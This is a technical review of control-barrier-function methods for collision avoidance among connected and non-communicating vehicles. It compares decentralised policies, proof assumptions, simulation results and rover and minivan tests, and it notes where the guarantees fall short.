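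*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* uses a more realistic setting, with 12 vehicles on the map of a real junction without signals in Aachen, Germany, and 16 on a nearby roundabout, with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Machine-learned policies drive the cars, and barrier functions filter their commands. The design aims for recursive feasibility, meaning that if the program has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. The future-focused barrier lacked this property in trial 137. One stage of the test uses human traffic that drones recorded at the two sites.

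## Proof and laboratory test for vehicles that do not communicate

When cars do not share their intended actions, each must run its own program, and two actions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Jankovic had worked on this problem at Ford before the future-focused barrier existed.

### Ford's earlier driving policies

Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, compared several policies that all use the present-distance barrier after the usual second differentiation. For vehicles A and B, the constraint then has the form

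s + c_A + c_B ≥ 0

where s is the surplus that remains if neither vehicle accelerates, and c_A and c_B are the contributions of their accelerations. A negative contribution uses up surplus. A central program knows all three numbers, but a vehicle on its own knows only s and its own contribution.

In the simplest host-only policy, the "decentralised follower", each vehicle takes full responsibility for avoiding the others and ignores what they may do. Suppose s is 6 and each of two vehicles has a planned action that contributes −5. Each calculates 6 − 5 = 1 and goes ahead, but the combined result is 6 − 5 − 5 = −4. In a simulation by Jankovic and Santillo, two vehicles collided in this way when both calculated that it was safe to accelerate, despite fresh measurements every 50 milliseconds.

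A second host-only policy, the "decentralised reciprocal", lets each vehicle use only half the surplus. This is safe as long as every vehicle's program has a solution. In one simulation, two vehicles passed a stationary one from opposite directions. The stationary vehicle's program had no solution, so it could not do its share to avoid a collision. The other two vehicles' programs still had solutions, and those vehicles kept going until there was a collision.

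*Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles* (Santillo and Jankovic, 2020) presents a predictor-corrector policy that uses observation to make up for the missing information. Each vehicle calculates the best action for every vehicle and carries out its own. It then compares the actions it expected from the others with the actions they took, and adds the difference to its next calculation as a known disturbance.

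Suppose A's acceleration must exceed B's by 2 metres per second squared to stay safe, and B holds its speed. A first assumes an even split, so it accelerates at 1 and expects B to brake at 1. When B does not brake, A accelerates at 1.5, then 1.75, halving the shortfall at each step. With steps of 50 milliseconds, A provides more than 95% of the required difference by itself within a quarter of a second.

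For two vehicles, Santillo and Jankovic prove that any violation of the constraint is on the order of the time step, even if the other vehicle does not cooperate. There is no general proof for more than two vehicles, though Jankovic and Santillo could not find a case in which the policy failed.

Each trial placed five discs of radius 2 inside a circle of radius 11, with random starting points and destinations, and all five discs followed the same policy. Every policy was tested on the same 100 arrangements. The table also includes CCS2, a compromise that calculates every disc's actions but does not use observations to correct them.

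| Policy | Trials not finished | Trials with an infeasible program | Closest distance between centres (safe: 4) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 12.98 |
| Decentralised follower | 3 | 27 | 3.63 | 17.44 |
| Decentralised reciprocal | 4 | 32 | 3.80 | 17.26 |
| CCS2 | 4 | 0 | 3.83 | 14.63 |
| Predictor-corrector | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 12.76 |

The distances are calculated from the lowest barrier values in the paper, and the average times exclude unfinished trials. The predictor-corrector policy matched the centralised benchmark without communication. Its worst overlap was about 0.002 units, compared with 0.37 for the decentralised follower.

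Jankovic and Santillo then enlarged the safe radius to cover each policy's worst violation. This stopped the collisions under both host-only policies but reduced liveness. Under the decentralised follower, unfinished trials rose from 3 to 11, and trials with an infeasible program rose from 27 to 37. The predictor-corrector results barely changed.

The discs could accelerate in any direction, which cars cannot. The policy requires the other vehicles' accelerations, and measurements of these tend to be noisy. In their later merging controller, Deshpande and Jankovic avoid this by filtering velocities instead. The vehicles in that system broadcast their positions and velocities ten times a second, but not their plans. With 20 vehicles, the slowest calculation took 12 milliseconds on a laptop.

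### How separate constraints add up

The future-focused barrier allows a simpler solution. Each car runs a host-only program, as in the decentralised follower, but there is no longer a surplus that both cars could count. Coasting leaves the predicted closest distance unchanged, so the barrier has zero drift, meaning that it changes only through the cars' actions. Black and colleagues base their decentralised guarantee on this property.

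With c_A and c_B now standing for what each car's acceleration contributes to dh_ff/dt, the two programs enforce

c_A ≥ −α(h_ff) and c_B ≥ −α(h_ff)

and adding them gives

dh_ff/dt = c_A + c_B ≥ −2α(h_ff)

Both cars still use the same allowance α(h_ff), but this allowance shrinks to zero as the barrier does. At the boundary, neither car may lower the barrier, so the barrier cannot become negative.

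Suppose that A is 12 metres from the crossing and B is 15 metres from it, on roads at right angles. Both are moving at 6 metres per second, and R is 1 metre. Their closest approach is 2.25 seconds away, when each will be 1.5 metres from the middle, A beyond it and B short of it. The squared distance will be 4.5, so the barrier is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. Its rate of change is

dh_ff/dt = 6.75(a_A − a_B)

where a_A and a_B are the cars' forward accelerations. With α(h) = 10h, each car may lower the barrier by at most 5 per second. A may therefore not brake harder than 0.74 metres per second squared, and B may not accelerate harder than 0.74. The constraint leaves A free to speed up and B free to slow down.

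If both cars go to their limits, the barrier function's value falls at 10 per second, which is 20 times its current value. The limits shrink as the value does, so the predicted gap stays above 2 metres even though neither car has information about the other's planned movements.

The guarantee requires that every car runs the same rule, no car is turning, and every car's program has a solution. For the no-turning condition, the argument needs only that each car's heading stays constant. Black and colleagues write this condition as a heading and slip angle of zero, though a zero heading would literally mean that every car points the same way. The smoothing in the formula leaves a drift of about one part in a billion in their simulations, and they suggest tightening the constraint by that amount.

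For cars driving straight, feasibility is a mild condition, because coasting satisfies each car's collision constraints in the same circumstances as under central control.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* goes further and proves that its decentralised filter is feasible from any state in a certified set, because each vehicle's backup manoeuvre satisfies that vehicle's own program. The program contains no other vehicle's action. Instead, the two vehicles in a pair divide the safety margin, and each may depart from its predicted backup manoeuvre only by its share. This guarantee also requires both vehicles to run the filter and nearby vehicles to coordinate.

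### A driver who follows no rule

Suppose a person driving B accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. That alone lowers the barrier by 13.5 per second, more than the 10 per second that the guarantee allows for both cars together. A's constraint contains no term for B's acceleration, so A may coast, or even brake at up to 0.74 metres per second squared. If A coasts, the barrier reaches zero in about 0.04 seconds.

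At that point the guarantee has failed, but the cars have not necessarily collided. Once the barrier is negative, A's constraint requires A to speed up. In a rough calculation where A responds at once, A accelerates about as hard as B, and the predicted gap drops from 2.12 metres to about 1.7, then recovers to just under 2 by the time the cars pass.

This works only if A has room to accelerate. If A is already at the speed limit, one constraint forbids acceleration while the other requires it, and the program has no solution. Braking to let B go first might be sensible, but the program rules it out because braking would at first shrink the predicted gap.

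An estimate of B's acceleration would help, as it does in the predictor-corrector policy. If A included B's observed acceleration of 2 metres per second squared in its constraint, A would have to accelerate at 1.26 metres per second squared or more from the start, and the barrier would fall no faster than 5 per second.

The proof allows the other cars' actions to be unknown, but it assumes that those cars obey the same constraint. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover human drivers or automated cars with different software. Black summarizes the proof too broadly in the conclusion to his dissertation, where he writes that the barrier preserved safety "in the presence of unknown actions taken by non-communicating vehicles".

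### Five rovers in the laboratory

In the physical test, Black and colleagues used five AION R1 ground rovers at a four-way crossing. Each rover had to go straight through, keep to a speed limit and avoid the others. Its controller calculated an acceleration and a turning rate 20 times a second and sent the matching speed and turning commands to the onboard motor controllers. A Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, supplied the rovers' positions.

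All five vehicles crossed without a collision or a deadlock. Some sped up to clear the crossing before a predicted conflict, while others braked and waited, as they should under a future-focused barrier. The test also shows that the calculation runs fast enough to control real machines.

The laboratory test is a demonstration and does not measure reliability. The paper does not report the number of runs or any comparison with the present-distance barrier or the predictor-corrector policy. It also omits the rovers' speeds and starting distances, so readers cannot tell how close the conflicts were. Motion capture gave the controllers far better position data than a car would get from its own sensors on a street with parked vehicles and rain. Every rover followed the same rule, so the test did not include the kind of driver that the guarantee does not cover.

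The paper is also inconsistent about which barrier the rovers used. Its abstract says the team demonstrated the future-focused barrier, but the experimental section and the figure caption say the rovers used the relaxed one. The detailed description is more likely to be right, and Black repeats it in his dissertation.

The published zero-drift proof covers only the unrelaxed barrier. The relaxed barrier H falls as two cars approach each other, even if both hold their speed, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

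A small extension seems to repair it for cars driving straight. Each car's constraint includes the whole of that fall, so each car must make up for all of it alone. With d as the drift, which is negative while the cars approach, adding the two constraints gives

dH/dt ≥ −2α(H) − d

The last term is positive, so the pair is safer than it needs to be. Both vehicles make up the same shortfall here, whereas under the decentralised follower both used the same safety margin, and that double counting caused collisions. The paper does not include this step. Double counting also makes feasibility harder to achieve here, since one car's brakes or engine must be able to offset the entire fall.

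Neither version of the argument fully matches the rover test. The rovers' controllers could change the turning rate, so the rovers may not have driven perfectly straight. The proof also assumes continuous control, while the rovers updated their commands every 0.05 seconds. The paper does not specify α(h) for this test, but if it was 10h, as in the simulations, two rovers at their limits under the unrelaxed barrier could use up almost exactly the whole margin in one step, and could overshoot it if updates were less frequent.

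### Merging traffic and unresponsive robots

Black used the relaxed barrier in two later studies, each time as part of another method. Both include vehicles that do not run the rule, so they partly fill the gap in the rover test.

One simulation had a car join a two-lane motorway with ten other vehicles. Only the merging car used barriers. The others followed a standard model of human driving, with desired gaps of 0.25 to 0.75 seconds, and travelled at about 30 metres per second. The merging car started at about 25 metres per second and would have hit one of them if it had followed its nominal acceleration. It could accelerate or brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 in the crossing simulations.

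Because the simulation also added random disturbances to the motion, Black put the relaxed barrier inside a "risk-aware" barrier, which limits the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time, here four seconds. With the limit at 1%, the car merged safely in all 1,000 trials, always behind the vehicle it had been on course to hit. With the limit at 12%, it merged safely in 914 of 1,000 trials, going ahead of that vehicle in about a quarter of those 914.

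The results stayed within both limits, and the car drove less conservatively under the looser one, as intended. They show that the relaxed barrier can be useful when only one vehicle runs it. But every trial used both the relaxed barrier and the risk-aware layer, which was meant to handle the disturbances, so the study does not isolate the relaxed barrier's contribution. The risk calculation also relied on noise effects that Black estimated from 1,000 simulated trials. Even a 1% chance of an unsafe merge would be far too high for a real motorway.

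The other study simulated a warehouse in which three robots had to pass through a narrow corridor and a junction that six other agents were crossing. The three robots did not communicate, but each tried to avoid all the other agents, while the six did not try to avoid anyone. Black combined each robot's constraints on speed, corridor walls and collisions into a single "consolidated" barrier, whose weights changed as the robot moved. The collision constraint was a relaxed future-focused barrier with a fixed gain on current distance, which fits the form in Theorem 2 more closely than the varying gain in the crossing simulations. All three robots reached their goals safely.

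He then tried the method on one AION R1 rover. A second rover stood directly between it and its goal, and a third suddenly drove across its path. The controlled rover steered away from the stationary one, slowed and swerved to avoid the moving one, and then reached its goal.

Unlike the five-rover crossing, this physical test included a moving vehicle that did not share responsibility for avoiding a collision. But it included only one such vehicle, and the controlled rover had a top speed of 1 metre per second and was free to swerve. Black presents the warehouse simulation and the rover test as single demonstrations and gives no success rates.

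### A minivan in Minnesota

A University of Minnesota project has taken barrier functions closer to a real junction, but did not test them on the road. Rajesh Rajamani, whose textbook supplied the vehicle model in the Michigan–Ford paper, led the work. The university's *Rural Intersection Safety for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* describes some barrier functions based on present conditions and others based on predictions, both built into quadratic programs that adjust the car's acceleration.

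Unlike the Michigan–Ford paper, this method assumes that equipment at the junction observes crossing vehicles and wirelessly sends the car information about their paths. The crossing vehicles need not transmit anything, and the information could help where a building or a bend hides them from the car's own sensors. In simulation, the controllers kept the required minimum distance, even with measurement noise and uncertainty about what the cross-traffic would do.

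For the field test, the team used a 2021 Chrysler Pacifica minivan at a junction with stop signs on two of its approaches. A roadside radar scanned for cross-traffic and radioed simple status updates to the minivan. The University of Minnesota's February 2026 article *Safety feature for AVs shows promise for avoiding intersection crashes* describes two scenarios. With no cross-traffic, the minivan stopped at the sign and then drove through. When the radar detected another vehicle, the minivan waited at the sign until the junction was clear.

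The test showed that the radar, the radio link and the vehicle worked together in simple conditions. The barrier-function controller was not running on the minivan in either scenario, so the evidence for it still comes from simulation. The University of Minnesota article mentions a trial of the controller on the minivan as a possible next step.
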